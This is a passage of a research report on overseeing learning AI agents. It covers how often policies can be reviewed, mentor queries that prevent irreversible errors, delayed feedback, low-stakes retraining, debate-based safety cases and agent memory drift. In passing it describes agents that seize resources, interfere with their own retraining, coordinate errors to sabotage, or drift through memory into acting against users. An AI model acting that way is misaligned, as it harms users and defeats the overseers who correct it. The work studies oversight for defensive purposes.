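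The first two rows are for optimal regret in the *tabular* case, where the agent can list all its states. The last row is for models with d features, explained below, and does not count losses during the trial.

A learner with a limit on batches sees its results only on the agreed dates, but it may plan a sequence of several policies for the next batch. A learner with a limit on policy changes may look at its results after every task, but every change counts towards the limit, including planned ones. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, note that both limits can make sense in practice, because monitoring some statistics may take far fewer resources than deploying a new policy.

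In the algorithm of Qiao and colleagues, the two counts can be far apart. The algorithm works like batched successive elimination but eliminates whole policies. In each stage, it goes through every combination of step, state and action and runs the surviving policy most likely to reach it. It then uses the data to estimate the performance of every surviving policy and drops those that are clearly worse than the best. Each pass can use up to HSA different policies, and there are about log log T stages. The paper also proves that no learner restricted to deterministic policies can achieve near-optimal regret with fewer policy changes, up to constant factors.

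If the shop's agent distinguishes 50 states and has ten actions and 20 steps per task, HSA is 10,000. Over a million steps, a supervisor who had to approve every deterministic policy would give roughly 43,000 approvals. A variant of the same algorithm needs only about H + log log T batches, or 24 by the same estimate. The workload therefore depends heavily on whether the supervisor can approve a plan for many policies at once.

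Randomised policies can also reduce the number of approvals. Zhang and colleagues combine the policies for each batch into a single randomised one, so their learner changes policy only when a new batch begins. It first makes two exploratory passes through the task, each with one batch for each of the H steps. It then eliminates policies in batches whose lengths follow the minimax schedule for bandits. For H = 20, exploration takes 40 batches and elimination takes a handful more.

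However, neither algorithm gives a practical review schedule. The one by Qiao and colleagues has to examine every surviving policy individually, which is impossible when there are 10^40 of them. The one by Zhang and colleagues avoids that problem, but its exploratory batches are too long to be practical. With the constants in its pseudocode, the second pass alone would take more than 10^20 tasks for a problem with two states, two actions and 20 steps. The theorems establish how the number of reviews grows, but a working system would need much shorter batches than the proofs can justify.

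### Regular reviews during a trial period

Huang and colleagues formally defined deployment complexity because many organizations can't change policy at arbitrary moments. A new recommendation system or treatment plan takes time to prepare and has to pass tests before anyone uses it. The researchers therefore require every batch to have the same maximum size, set in advance, and ask how many batches a learner needs to deliver a nearly optimal policy. The size must also be realistic, because one deployment would be enough if the batch were large enough, as 10^20 claims would be for the shop.

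They study *linear* models, which are useful when there are too many states to list. Such a model describes each state-action pair by d numbers, called features, and assumes that rewards and next-state probabilities are linear in those features. A learner can then apply what it learns about one pair to others with similar features.

With deterministic policies, the number of deployments has to grow in proportion to dH. In the proof, the learner must find one slightly better state among (d − 1)(H − 1) candidates, and each candidate takes a different policy to reach. Deploying one deterministic policy tests at most one candidate, however many tasks the deployment includes. For d = 10 and H = 20, there are 171 candidates, and a learner with fewer than 86 deployments has at least a 10% chance of naming the wrong policy on some problem of this kind.

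A randomised policy can test many candidates in one deployment. At the start of each task, the agent draws one policy from a list and follows it to the end, much as a website shows different versions of a page to different visitors. The learner can then explore a task of H steps in H deployments, one for each step. The chain argument shows that, in general, no constant number of deployments is enough for tasks of every length, although earlier simulations had suggested that one might be.

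An algorithm that needs few reviews may need a great many tasks. *Near-Optimal Deployment Efficiency in Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Qiao and Wang, 2022) gives an algorithm that finishes in H deployments and needs about d²H⁵/ε² tasks, where ε is the acceptable shortfall in reward per task. For d = 10, H = 20 and a shortfall of 1 out of a possible 20, that is 320 million tasks, ignoring constants and logarithms. The paper cites a lower bound of d²H²/ε², or 40,000 tasks, so a better algorithm or analysis might greatly reduce the figure.

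Qiao and Wang also show that no learner with optimal regret can be efficient in its number of deployments. The two goals conflict for the same reason that equal spacing is a disadvantage in bandits. The first batch has to be short, and here every other batch must be the same size, so a million tasks require about 1,000 batches. A shop that wants few regular reviews has to accept larger losses during the trial.

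### Updating when the information has doubled

Many learners have no fixed schedule and change policy only when they have twice as much information as at the last change. In the simplest version, the learner counts how often it has taken each action in each state at each step, and updates its policy whenever one of these counts has doubled. Waiting for a count to double makes the learner's random error at most about √2 (1.4) times what it would be with the latest data.

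Under this rule, updates are frequent early and rare later. Suppose one count rises by one with every claim, at 1,000 claims a day. The updates come after claims 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so ten fall on the first day and only ten more in the next 999 days, the last on day 525. Each of the HSA counts can double only about log T times, so the total number of updates is at most about HSA log T.

Simple counts don't work when the agent rarely sees the same state twice. For problems with features, Qiao, Yin and Wang (2023), in *Logarithmic Switching Cost in Reinforcement Learning beyond Linear MDPs*, measure information by the determinant of a matrix built from the features of all the agent's past actions. The determinant rises sharply when the agent does something new and only slightly when it repeats itself. The learner keeps one matrix for each step of the task and updates its policy when any determinant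 has doubled. This limits the number of policy changes to the order of dH log N, where d is the number of features, H the number of steps and N the number of tasks. For ten features, 20 steps and a million tasks, a direct calculation gives a maximum of about 3,300 changes. The paper also proves that any learner whose average regret goes to zero needs at least on the order of dH changes.

The rule works better than a fixed calendar when the agent encounters something new late in the run. If a courier introduces a new form on day 600, the counts for that form start from zero and updates become frequent again. However, the rule depends only on what the agent has done, not on how well it worked. If a familiar action stops working on day 600, its count is already so high that the next update may be hundreds of days away.

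The rule also requires a person or program to check the data after every task. Yin and colleagues point out that a learner using the rule may change policy only about log T times and still need as many as T batches. A program could do the counting and call the supervisor when an update is due, but a supervisor could not easily approve ten new policies in one day.

For tabular problems, policy elimination needs fewer changes than doubling because it replaces a factor of log T with log log T. Qiao and colleagues calculate that this reduces the factor from 11.5 to 2.4 for a run of 100,000 steps. In 2025, Yin and colleagues listed achieving the same improvement for linear models as an open problem.

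### What the restarts hide

All these results assume that the environment resets after each task. In the chain example, the agent learns by letting nearly 7,000 claims fail, and the model counts only the money lost on those claims. A real courier might refuse to deal with the shop after the first thousand failures. If one of the agent's actions deleted the customer records, the model would restore them before the next task. The regret bounds therefore do not cover errors whose damage outlasts the task.

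Because the models keep the policy fixed until the restart after each task, every review also falls between tasks. An agent that spends a month on one project would have its daily reviews in the middle of the task, and it couldn't start over to try another route. Learning without restarts requires other assumptions, such as a mentor who can advise the agent before it acts.

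## Theory: irreversible mistakes and answers that come late

An agent that can't start over can still learn safely if it can ask a mentor what to do. But in the published theorems, the mentor must answer some of its questions before the agent acts. Most of the questions can be answered in a daily review, but that is too late for those whose answers prevent irreversible errors.

In the model of Plaut, Zhu and Russell, the chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps is the product of the chances on each step. The agent never observes the per-step chances, because in practice people see only whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from queries, each of which reveals the action the mentor would take for one input. Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps minus the agent's. Both regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for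 help should approach zero as T grows.

### Why a few questions are not enough in general

Without further assumptions, no algorithm can achieve both goals. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if the number of queries grows more slowly than T, the worst-case regret tends to 1. This means that in the worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe where the mentor would be certain to avoid one. This holds even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows them all in advance.

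The proof divides the range from 0 to 1 into f equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is always safe. The other carries a risk that rises from zero at the section's edges to L/(2f) in the middle, where L limits how fast risk can change as the input changes. Both actions are safe at the edges, so the safe action can differ from one section to the next without a sudden jump in risk. A query in one section therefore reveals nothing about the others, and the agent can only guess in a section where it has made no query.

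Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. At least 9,000 sections never get a query, and about 900,000 inputs fall there. The agent guesses wrong on about half of them. A wrong guess has, on average, a one in 40,000 chance of causing catastrophe, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe over 450,000 wrong guesses is about one in 77,000.

The number of sections must be between the number of queries and the number of steps. With a million sections, each mistake would do so little harm that an agent that was wrong on every step would still have at least a 61% chance of survival. A suitable number always exists as long as the share of steps with queries goes to zero.

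### When the agent can rely on earlier advice

Plaut, Zhu and Russell avoid this result by assuming that the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. The mentor in the construction above might follow any of 2^10,000 patterns. A mentor who refunds every order below some amount and refuses every order above it is much easier to learn from, because each answer narrows down where the cut-off can be.

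One measure of a policy class's simplicity is its *VC dimension*. For two actions, this is the largest number of inputs on which the class has a policy that gives each combination of answers. The refund rule has a VC dimension of 1, since no cut-off can refund the larger of two orders and refuse the smaller. A class with a finite VC dimension is simple enough if the inputs are not too concentrated in any small region. If an adversary can choose the inputs, the theorem instead requires a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner when some policy in the class is always right.

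The agent also needs a reason to trust advice about one input when it meets another. The assumption that supplies it is *local generalisation*. Write s for the current input, s′ for an earlier one, π^m(s) for the mentor's action on s, and μ(s, a) for the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a on s. Then

|μ(s, π^m(s)) − μ(s, π^m(s′))| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′).

If the supervisor approved a refund on a $40 order, approving one on a $41 order should be almost as safe as doing whatever the supervisor would do there. This assumption fails if the risk jumps at $40.50, for example if a bank freezes the account after any larger refund. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues reply that a good description of the inputs would place the two orders far apart. In their example, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on a medical scan usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If they don't,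 the description should include whatever makes them different.

The agent doesn't need to know L or the full description, only how far a new input is from the nearest earlier one. Even this is demanding, and the paper acknowledges that reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs is an open problem. Both assumptions are necessary for the theorem. The impossibility construction satisfies local generalisation but has too many possible mentors. Without local generalisation, avoiding catastrophe is also impossible in general, even for a class with finite VC dimension.

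### How the algorithm decides when to ask

The algorithm combines a safety rule with a *default learner*, which is any learner that would do well if catastrophe were impossible. On each step:

1. The default learner proposes an action, using only the answers it received on earlier steps.
2. The agent searches its record of safety advice for the nearest input on which the mentor recommended that same action.
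3. If the nearest one is more than a distance ε away, the agent asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and adds the answer to the record.
4. Otherwise, the agent takes the proposed action.

The third item produces what can be called *safety queries*. The agent also makes *training queries* at random, with the same small probability on every step. The default learner uses the answers to improve its later proposals.

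Whether an input counts as familiar depends on the action being considered. If the supervisor has approved a refund on a $41 order, the agent may refund a $40 order without asking. But if the default learner proposes closing the customer's account instead, the agent has to ask, because the supervisor has never recommended that for a similar complaint.

The two parts of the algorithm limit different things. Let R be the expected number of steps on which the default learner's proposal differs from the mentor's action. If the input is unfamiliar, the mentor's answer replaces the mistaken proposal and no harm follows. If the input is familiar, the mentor recommended the same action within a distance ε, so by local generalisation the mistake adds at most L·ε to the risk. The agent's chance of getting through the run is therefore at most

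L · ε · R

below the mentor's.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues set ε to T^(−1/(n+1)) and the number of training queries, k, to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the length of the run and n is the number of input dimensions. The number of mistakes, R, is then about T/k, or T^(1/(2n+2)), and the bound is about T^(−1/(2n+2)).

For a million steps and inputs described by one number, such as the value of an order, ε is 0.001 and k is about 31,600. The default learner makes about 32 mistakes. If L is 1, each adds at most 0.001 to the risk, so the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is within about 3 percentage points of the mentor's. These figures leave out constants and a logarithm, and the logarithm alone would raise the 3 points to more than 30. They show how the bound changes with T and n, but the shop couldn't use them as a safety estimate.

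The earlier paper by Plaut, Zhu and Russell uses a particular default learner. For the same run, its bound is about 1 percentage point, but its method needs about 100,000 queries instead of about 34,000.

Both results weaken quickly as inputs become more complicated, because the mentor's advice has to cover the whole space of possible inputs. If each complaint takes ten numbers to describe, the later paper's bound allows a gap of 53 percentage points after a million steps, and the agent asks more than 530,000 questions. The paper suggests that a set of earlier examples could greatly reduce this burden, because the theorem's agent starts with no knowledge.

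### Long projects without restarts

The same algorithm also works in Markov decision processes that never restart, where an action can lead to a state the agent cannot come back from. The agent now has to earn reward as well as avoid disaster. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues prove that the algorithm's total regret is at most T + 1 times the bound above. For one-dimensional inputs and a million steps, this limits regret to about 32,000 units out of a possible million, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

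The agent can fall behind a mentor who starts from the same state by doing worse in the states it reaches or by reaching worse states. The proof treats these separately, and the second is harder. The paper assumes that an action the mentor recommended in a similar state leads to nearly the same distribution of next states as the mentor's own action would. Each familiar mistake therefore shifts the agent's probabilities of reaching any group of states by at most L·ε, and R mistakes shift them by at most L·ε·R. Even if every shift leads to a state with no further reward, the expected loss is at most T·L·ε·R.

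This argument works only if the bound holds for every definition of a bad state. It does, because the agent never sees the risks or rewards, so its behaviour is the same whatever they are.

### Which answers can wait

The default learner proposes its action before it sees the answer to a training query from the same step. The theorem therefore doesn't require the mentor to be present for those queries, but it assumes the answers arrive before the next step. With a safety query, the agent takes the action the mentor recommends, so the answer has to arrive before the agent acts.

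Most of the queries are for training. In the one-dimensional example, the agent makes about 31,600 training queries, or 32 for every 1,000 decisions. A supervisor could answer them in the evening by noting what they would have done for 32 random log entries. The agent also makes at most about 1,000 safety queries for each possible action, mainly at the start. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the supervisor would always recommend the same action, which the default learner also proposes. A direct calculation, which is not in the paper, gives about 470 safety queries on the first day, 120 on the second and 50 on the third.

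Daily review is therefore least suitable at the beginning, when almost half of the agent's decisions need an answer in advance. It becomes unsuitable again whenever the shop starts handling something new.

### How late the training answers may be

Suppose someone is always available for safety queries, but answers to training queries arrive only at the end of each batch of B steps. No published theorem covers this case. The derivation below combines the bound of Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues with earlier results on delay.

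The simplest method is the rotation of copies that Joulani and colleagues use in adversarial problems. *Online Estimation via Offline Estimation* (2024) calls it a standard result and traces it to 2002. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) applies it to a learner that, like this one, sees outcomes only when it requests them. With B copies of the default learner, each copy handles T/B steps and makes k/B training queries. Each copy's mistake bound depends on the ratio of steps to queries, which is still T/k, so the B copies together may make B times as many mistakes as one learner with immediate answers.

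The bound becomes B × T^(−1/(2n+2)), which goes to zero only if B grows more slowly than T^(1/(2n+2)). For one-dimensional inputs and a million steps, T^(1/(2n+2)) is about 32 steps, or less than an hour of the shop's day. By contrast, in a simple bandit problem with fixed average values, batches of up to about √T, or 1,000 steps, keep the regret near its usual rate. The average regret in that problem goes to zero as long as B grows more slowly than T.

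However, 32 steps is too pessimistic. Joulani and colleagues show that the agent needs only one more copy than the largest number of answers outstanding at any time. A copy that made no training query can act again on the next step, because it has no answer to wait for. In the example, only 3.2% of steps have a training query, so a batch of 1,000 steps leaves about 32 answers outstanding by the evening. The agent therefore needs about 33 copies instead of 1,000, or somewhat more than 33 to allow for busy days.

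In general, about B × k/T answers are outstanding at the end of a batch. Multiplying the original T/k mistakes by 1 + B × k/T gives T/k + B. The delay therefore adds about B mistakes instead of multiplying their number by B, and the bound becomes

L · ε · (T/k + B).

With the paper's choice of ε, this goes to zero if B grows more slowly than T^(1/(n+1)). The table compares the two calculations for a million steps, with L = 1 and without constants or logarithms.

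| Numbers describing each input (n) | Bound with immediate answers | Batch length at which the bound reaches 1: one copy per step | Batch length at which the bound reaches 1: one copy per outstanding answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 32 | about 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 10 | about 100 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 3 | about 10 |

A bound of 1 guarantees nothing, so a useful batch must be much shorter than these figures. With batches of 100 steps and one-dimensional inputs, the better calculation gives a bound of 0.13, about four times as high as with immediate answers. With daily review, the bound just reaches 1.

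The shop could make the agent more cautious by reducing ε. With ε at 0.0001 instead of 0.001, daily training answers would give a bound of about 0.10. But the agent would then treat far more inputs as unfamiliar, and the maximum number of safety queries, which someone has to answer immediately, would rise from about 1,000 to about 10,000 per action. More training queries would not help, because they reduce T/k but leave B unchanged.

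For two-dimensional inputs, the trade is no longer worthwhile. Daily review would require a distance ε well below 0.001, where the limit on safety queries exceeds a million per action, more than the number of steps in the run.

These calculations give upper bounds, so they don't prove that longer batches must fail. Joulani and colleagues did not know whether their bound was the best possible when feedback is incomplete. For some other problems, researchers have since found methods with smaller losses. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) separates regret into a part that doesn't depend on delay and a part caused by the learner's drift while it waits. The result covers smoothly varying choices with recoverable losses, but a similar analysis might improve the bounds here.

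### What happens if the safety answers are late

A delay in the safety answers is much more serious. A version of the "Heaven or Hell" problem, derived here, shows that no algorithm can make up for this delay. The agent has two actions. One is safe, and the mentor always recommends it. The other causes an immediate catastrophe. The agent can't tell them apart, and its first review comes after its first step, so it has to guess. Its chance of survival is therefore at most 50%, however long the run is.

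This example satisfies all the assumptions of the positive theorem. The class contains only two policies, and local generalisation holds because the mentor's advice is the same everywhere. A single answer before the first step would make the agent safe for the whole run.

The supervisor could prevent this failure by advising the agent before it starts, but the same problem returns when an input is far from all earlier ones. Local generalisation limits the extra risk of a familiar mistake to L·ε, or 0.001 in the earlier example, but it allows a risk of 0.5 at a distance of 0.5 from any relevant advice.

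Less extreme risks also accumulate. Suppose a new courier starts work and its parcels lead to 50 complaints a day. An agent that could phone its supervisor would ask about the first complaint and could then treat the rest as familiar. An agent that has to wait for a review must guess how to handle every complaint until then. Assume that each guess has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an irreversible error, and that 20 changes like this occur in 1,000 days, each just after a review.

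| Time between reviews | Guesses after each change | Chance of an irreversible error after one change | Chance over all 20 changes | Complaints delayed over 20 changes if the agent waits instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a day | 25 | 2.5% | 39% | 500 |
| One day | 50 | 4.9% | 63% | 1,000 |
| One week | 350 | 30% | 99.9% | 7,000 |

Waiting loses much less in this case. Even if every delayed complaint were a complete loss, an agent with daily reviews would lose only 0.1% of the million complaints it handles. Waiting also removes the risk from guessing, provided that the delay does no lasting harm. A shop can usually hold a complaint overnight, but a self-driving car can't stop on a motorway until the evening review.

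A new agent would have to wait more often. With one-dimensional inputs and ε at 0.001, it would hold all 1,000 complaints on the first day. If the supervisor then advised on the whole log every evening, and the default learner followed the nearest advice, the agent would hold about 135 complaints on the second day and 18 on the third. It would hold fewer than 1,200 in total, but the supervisor would have to advise on thousands.

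Waiting is useful here because the agent eventually gets an answer. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent with no mentor. It can either follow an existing policy or abstain. Abstaining always earns zero and reveals nothing about what the policy would have earned. They prove that if every input is far from the familiar ones, no algorithm can make the average regret go to zero.

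The proof compares a world in which the policy always earns 1 with a world in which it causes a loss that grows with distance from the familiar inputs. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart until it acts. Never acting loses T units in the good world, while acting even once loses about L × T in the bad world, because the construction places the inputs at distance T. Liaw and Plaut mention that an agent may have to stay safe by itself until help arrives, but their theorem doesn't include that help. An evening review would change the problem, since a mentor could tell the agent which world it is in without the agent having to act.

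### Other models with a mentor

Two earlier models use different methods to decide when to ask for help, but they also need the mentor immediately.

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) considers an agent with a finite list of hypotheses about how its environment works and how its advisor behaves. On any step, the agent can let the advisor act in its place. The advisor never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and takes the best action with at least some small probability. The agent can therefore treat an action as safe if the advisor might take it under every still-plausible hypothesis. If the agent isn't sure that its preferred action is safe, it delegates.

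Kosoy's agent values future rewards less than immediate ones, so its effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps, where γ is the value of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. For an effective horizon of a million steps, the theorem gives a total regret of about 32,000 and about 32 delegations, ignoring constants that grow quickly with the number of hypotheses. The number of delegations is low partly because the agent only has to decide between a few known possibilities, whereas Plaut and co-authors' agent has to cover a continuous space.

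The agent in Kosoy's algorithm chooses a new plan at regular intervals, also about 32 steps long in this example. These intervals resemble a review schedule, but the agent may need to delegate at any step, so the advisor must always be available even though the agent rarely needs help.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows far more general environments. Its agent selects models of the world, starting with the most probable, until they account for a chosen share β of its belief, for example 95%. It then follows the policy with the best worst-case result among those models. The agent can ask a mentor to choose the action on any step.

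Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before, even if its designers couldn't describe the event in advance. For any such event, the agent's full set of models includes one that matches the real world until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. Past observations can't rule this model out, because the event has never happened. If the pessimism parameter β is high enough, this model is among those the agent uses to compute worst-case values, so any action that would cause the event has a worst-case value of zero.

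The probability that the agent causes the event is at most (1 − β)/(c·w), where w is the agent's initial belief in the true model and c is its initial belief in the model with the disaster, relative to w. If c·w is 0.001, β must be 99.999% to bring this bound down to 1%. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of asking goes to zero, but they give no bound on how long this takes. The general form of their agent requires too much computation to build.

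The agent asks for help when the mentor might know a better policy or when every available action has a worst-case value of zero. The paper doesn't discuss late answers, but its proof suggests that they would have different effects in the two cases. If the agent has an action with a positive worst-case value, taking it can't cause the unprecedented event, as long as the warning model is still in the set. A mentor who came only in the evening could therefore demonstrate better policies then, and the delay would reduce the agent's performance but not its safety. If every action has a worst-case value of zero, the agent has no safe action to take on its own, and the safety proof depends on the mentor acting at that step.

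This is nearly the same as the division between training queries and safety queries. In both models, advice that improves the agent's policy can come later, but advice that replaces an unsafe action has to arrive before the agent acts.

### Theorems with late human answers

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published theorem that covers both irreversible errors and a mentor who is available only at set times. The nearest results concern human experts who answer late because they are busy.

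*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies an online platform whose algorithm sends some posts to human reviewers. The reviews also teach the algorithm, but they arrive late when reviewers have too much work. Earlier models of this kind assumed that the human answered immediately for a fixed cost.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that can accept a language model's answer to a question or send the question to a queue for human experts, who are always right. The system has access to the model's confidence in each answer, but starts without data on how often answers at each confidence level are correct. It can estimate this only from questions sent to the experts, once they have answered. It gets no feedback on whether the answers it accepts from the model are right.

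Their algorithm starts with a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy, so it sends more questions to the experts and gets more information. It also counts a penalty for each step a question waits, so a question worth sending to an expert when the queue is empty may not be worth sending when the queue is long. If an expert finishes one question per step with probability p, the average total penalty for clearing a queue of b questions is b(b + 1)/(2p) times the penalty for one question waiting one step. The total for a queue of 50 is therefore almost four times the total for a queue of 25.

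With K confidence levels, the regret is at most about √(KT), and it grows only with log T when the right decision is clear at every level. Saketos and colleagues prove that these rates are nearly the best possible. A late answer in this model delays one question and causes a known loss, so a system can perform well even when experts are slow.

The theorem does not apply to the shop, for two reasons. Its model has no irreversible errors, because every wrong answer carries the same limited penalty. The model also assumes that the number of questions the experts can answer is drawn independently from the same distribution at each step, which excludes a supervisor who answers nothing for 999 steps and then reads the whole queue. A theorem for daily review would need to replace the random expert capacity with a fixed timetable and give the agent a safe way to handle unfamiliar inputs until the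 supervisor arrives.

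## Theory: what the agent may do between reviews

Whether a daily review is enough depends on how much harm the agent can do in a day. An organization can limit that harm by reviewing more often or by restricting what the agent may do between reviews.

### When only the average matters

Under Christiano's low-stakes condition, only average behaviour over long periods matters, so the agent doesn't have to handle unfamiliar inputs well the first time. If a new courier brings a new kind of complaint, the agent may mishandle it for a day, but the day's mistakes do little harm and the supervisor retrains the agent on those complaints.

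Christiano defines the value of a decision as what would follow if the agent made it and then acted ideally ever after. Under this definition, the agent's total loss is the sum of its losses on the inputs it met. Retraining on those inputs therefore reduces this total, without anyone having to predict which strange inputs might appear. For learning problems with a simple (convex) structure, a standard theorem then limits the total loss. No such proof exists for neural networks, though Christiano expects them to behave similarly.

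Many real deployments may not meet the condition. An agent that can delete records, seize resources or interfere with its own retraining could do lasting damage before the next update. Christiano replies that low-stakes problems are an easier part of making AI systems act as people intend, and that researchers can work on them first and deal with catastrophes separately. Even the easier part can be dangerous. With safeguards that forced every large change to happen in thousands of small steps, AI systems could still make the world steadily worse if people didn't understand the steps.

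Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, design a deployment to meet the condition. An AI research agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a paper. Developers then reset the data centre. During the run, AI systems evaluate every action through debate, and the agent is retrained every k steps. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues assume that every error does as much harm as possible, but that serious sabotage takes at least Z bad actions in one run.

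Suppose a run has 10,000 actions, 0.1% of them are bad, and Z is 30. If errors are independent, the chance of 30 bad actions in one run is about one in four million. Without resets, bad actions could build up from run to run, and the chance of reaching 30 within three runs would be about 52%. An agent that coordinated its errors could do worse than this calculation suggests.

Buhl and colleagues give a bound on total loss of order ρk√T + ρε′T. As before, ρ is the most that one decision can matter and k is the delay before retraining. ε′ is the share of errors that remains even when training works as intended. More frequent retraining reduces the first term but not the second. They do not consider the argument strong with current techniques, and it fails wherever a few errors can do great harm.

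### The longest safe interval

Suppose the agent is a margin D away from irreversible harm and can close that margin at a speed of at most v. In the worst case, a fault begins just after a review. The agent then does damage until the next review, and continues while the supervisor finds the fault and stops it. The review interval plus this response time must therefore be less than D/v. This report derives the limit from Christiano's condition by treating D as a fixed limit on ρk.

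Suppose the shop can tolerate an irreversible loss of $10,000, and its refund agent takes 960 actions a day, or 40 an hour. If the supervisor reviews the agent daily and responds instantly, the shop can let each action risk an irreversible loss of about $10. The table shows the limit if the supervisor needs two hours to respond.

| Time between reviews | Actions before the agent stops | Irreversible exposure allowed per action |
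|---|---|---|
| One day | 1,040 | $9.62 |
| Half a day | 560 | $17.86 |
| One hour | 120 | $83 |
| None (continuous review) | 80 | $125 |

With a two-hour response time, even continuous review can't raise the limit above $125. Reducing the number of risky actions raises it more. If only eight of the 960 daily actions can cause irreversible loss, roughly the share Anthropic found among tool calls, each of those eight may risk about $1,150 under daily review.

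The shop could also use software that adds up the irreversible exposure since the last review and stops the agent at $10,000. This works for any interval, but the agent may then sit idle for much of the day. If a single action can delete the customer records, no interval is short enough, because that action alone exceeds the margin. Even where D/v gives a safe maximum, a shorter interval may be cheaper, depending on what each review costs.

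### Safety between measurements

Control engineers have a more developed theory of the same problem. A digital controller measures a machine's state at fixed intervals and holds its command constant in between, much as an agent keeps its policy between reviews. Engineers describe the safe region with a *control barrier function*, which measures how close the machine is to the region's boundary. The machine stays safe if its speed towards the boundary falls to zero as it gets there.

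In *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021) explain that checking this rule only at each measurement isn't enough, because the machine can break it before the next one, so the controller needs a margin. In an interval T, a machine with top speed Δ moves at most TΔ, so a margin proportional to T keeps it safe. Breeden and colleagues also derive a margin that shrinks with T², based on the machine's greatest acceleration towards the boundary. In a simulation of a vehicle steering round an obstacle, reducing T from 0.1 to 0.01 cut the first margin from 0.54 to 0.054 and the second from 0.013 to 0.00013. Only controllers with the second kind of margin could take the vehicle through a corridor 0.3 units wide.

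They also prove how long the interval can be. If the controller can always move a machine at the boundary away from it at speed m, and acceleration back towards the boundary is at most M, the interval can be up to 2m/M, unless the controller's settings impose a shorter limit. This is the time a machine leaving the boundary at speed m would take to return under acceleration M. By analogy, an organization that can repair damage quickly can review less often than one that can only stop it.

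*Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) gives a condition that compares the machine's safety at successive measurements and adds a buffer for what may happen between them. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) uses a backup controller to keep the machine safe when commands take effect late, as a slow supervisor's would.

These proofs require equations for how the machine moves, and nobody has such equations for an agent that handles complaints. The shop can know how fast its agent can act only if it enforces a limit from outside the agent, such as a cap on refunds per hour.

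### Acting under a frozen policy

The simplest rule lets the agent act under the policy approved at the last review without changing it, which keeps the supervisor's evidence relevant. If the supervisor checks 1,000 randomly chosen decisions and finds no errors, the error rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. This bound still applies the next day if the policy and the mix of complaints stay the same. If the agent updates itself overnight, the sample comes from a policy that is no longer in use.

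A frozen policy can still fail on unfamiliar inputs, so the agent may need to ask its mentor about them. Freezing the policy also prevents the agent from learning until the next review. In the earlier examples, that delay led to at most 50 fewer satisfied customers in the choice between vouchers and refunds, but nearly 7,000 failed claims in the 20-step courier procedure.

An agent's policy can change even when its language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are frozen. Many agents write notes about past work and read them before later decisions. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) gives the example of a service agent that starts offering refunds to customers who haven't asked for them. In one of the paper's experiments, an agent's safety stayed stable as its memory grew, then collapsed at round 60, so a review at round 50 might have found nothing wrong.

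Good results can cause this kind of change. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) studies agents that store interactions with good feedback and use them to guide decisions in similar cases. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarising can also distort an agent's memory, strengthening a user's mild preference until the agent acts against what the user wanted. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), unsafe behaviour fell substantially when researchers removed the accumulated memory. To freeze an agent's policy, the shop must therefore freeze its notes, instructions and tools as well as its weights. The agent can keep the context of a complaint while handling it, but should discard that context afterwards.

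### Learning without applying the lessons

An agent can also learn during the day without acting on what it learns. It writes proposed lessons to a separate store, and the supervisor approves or rejects them in the evening. As long as the agent can't read that store while handling complaints, it behaves exactly as it would under a frozen policy. It loses the same amount of work as it would under that policy, but the supervisor starts the review with specific proposals.

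*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends keeping the original record unchanged and writing lessons to a second store, each with its source attached. The supervisor can then delete a bad lesson and rebuild the store without it. If the agent overwrites its own notes, nobody can recover the lost observations.

The supervisor still has to judge a proposal without seeing its results, because the log contains only the outcomes of what the agent did. A new policy may look better just because the agent tried some action twice and was lucky both times.

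### Changing only what the data support

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) gives a method for avoiding such mistakes. It counts how often each action appears in the log for each state. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the approved policy's probability of taking that action. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold.

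Suppose the approved policy for broken kettles is to send a replacement 60% of the time, pay a refund 30% of the time and offer a voucher 10% of the time. The log contains hundreds of replacements and refunds but only three vouchers. Even if all three vouchers worked, the new policy still offers vouchers 10% of the time and uses the better of the other two actions for the remaining 90%.

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy is at most ζ worse than the approved one, where

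ζ = 4V/(1 − γ) · √((2/N) · log(2SA · 2^S/δ)) − estimated improvement.

Here N is the threshold, S and A are again the numbers of states and actions, V is the largest possible total reward, and γ discounts later rewards, as in Kosoy's model. The theorem assumes that the approved policy produced the log and that the learner is given that policy.

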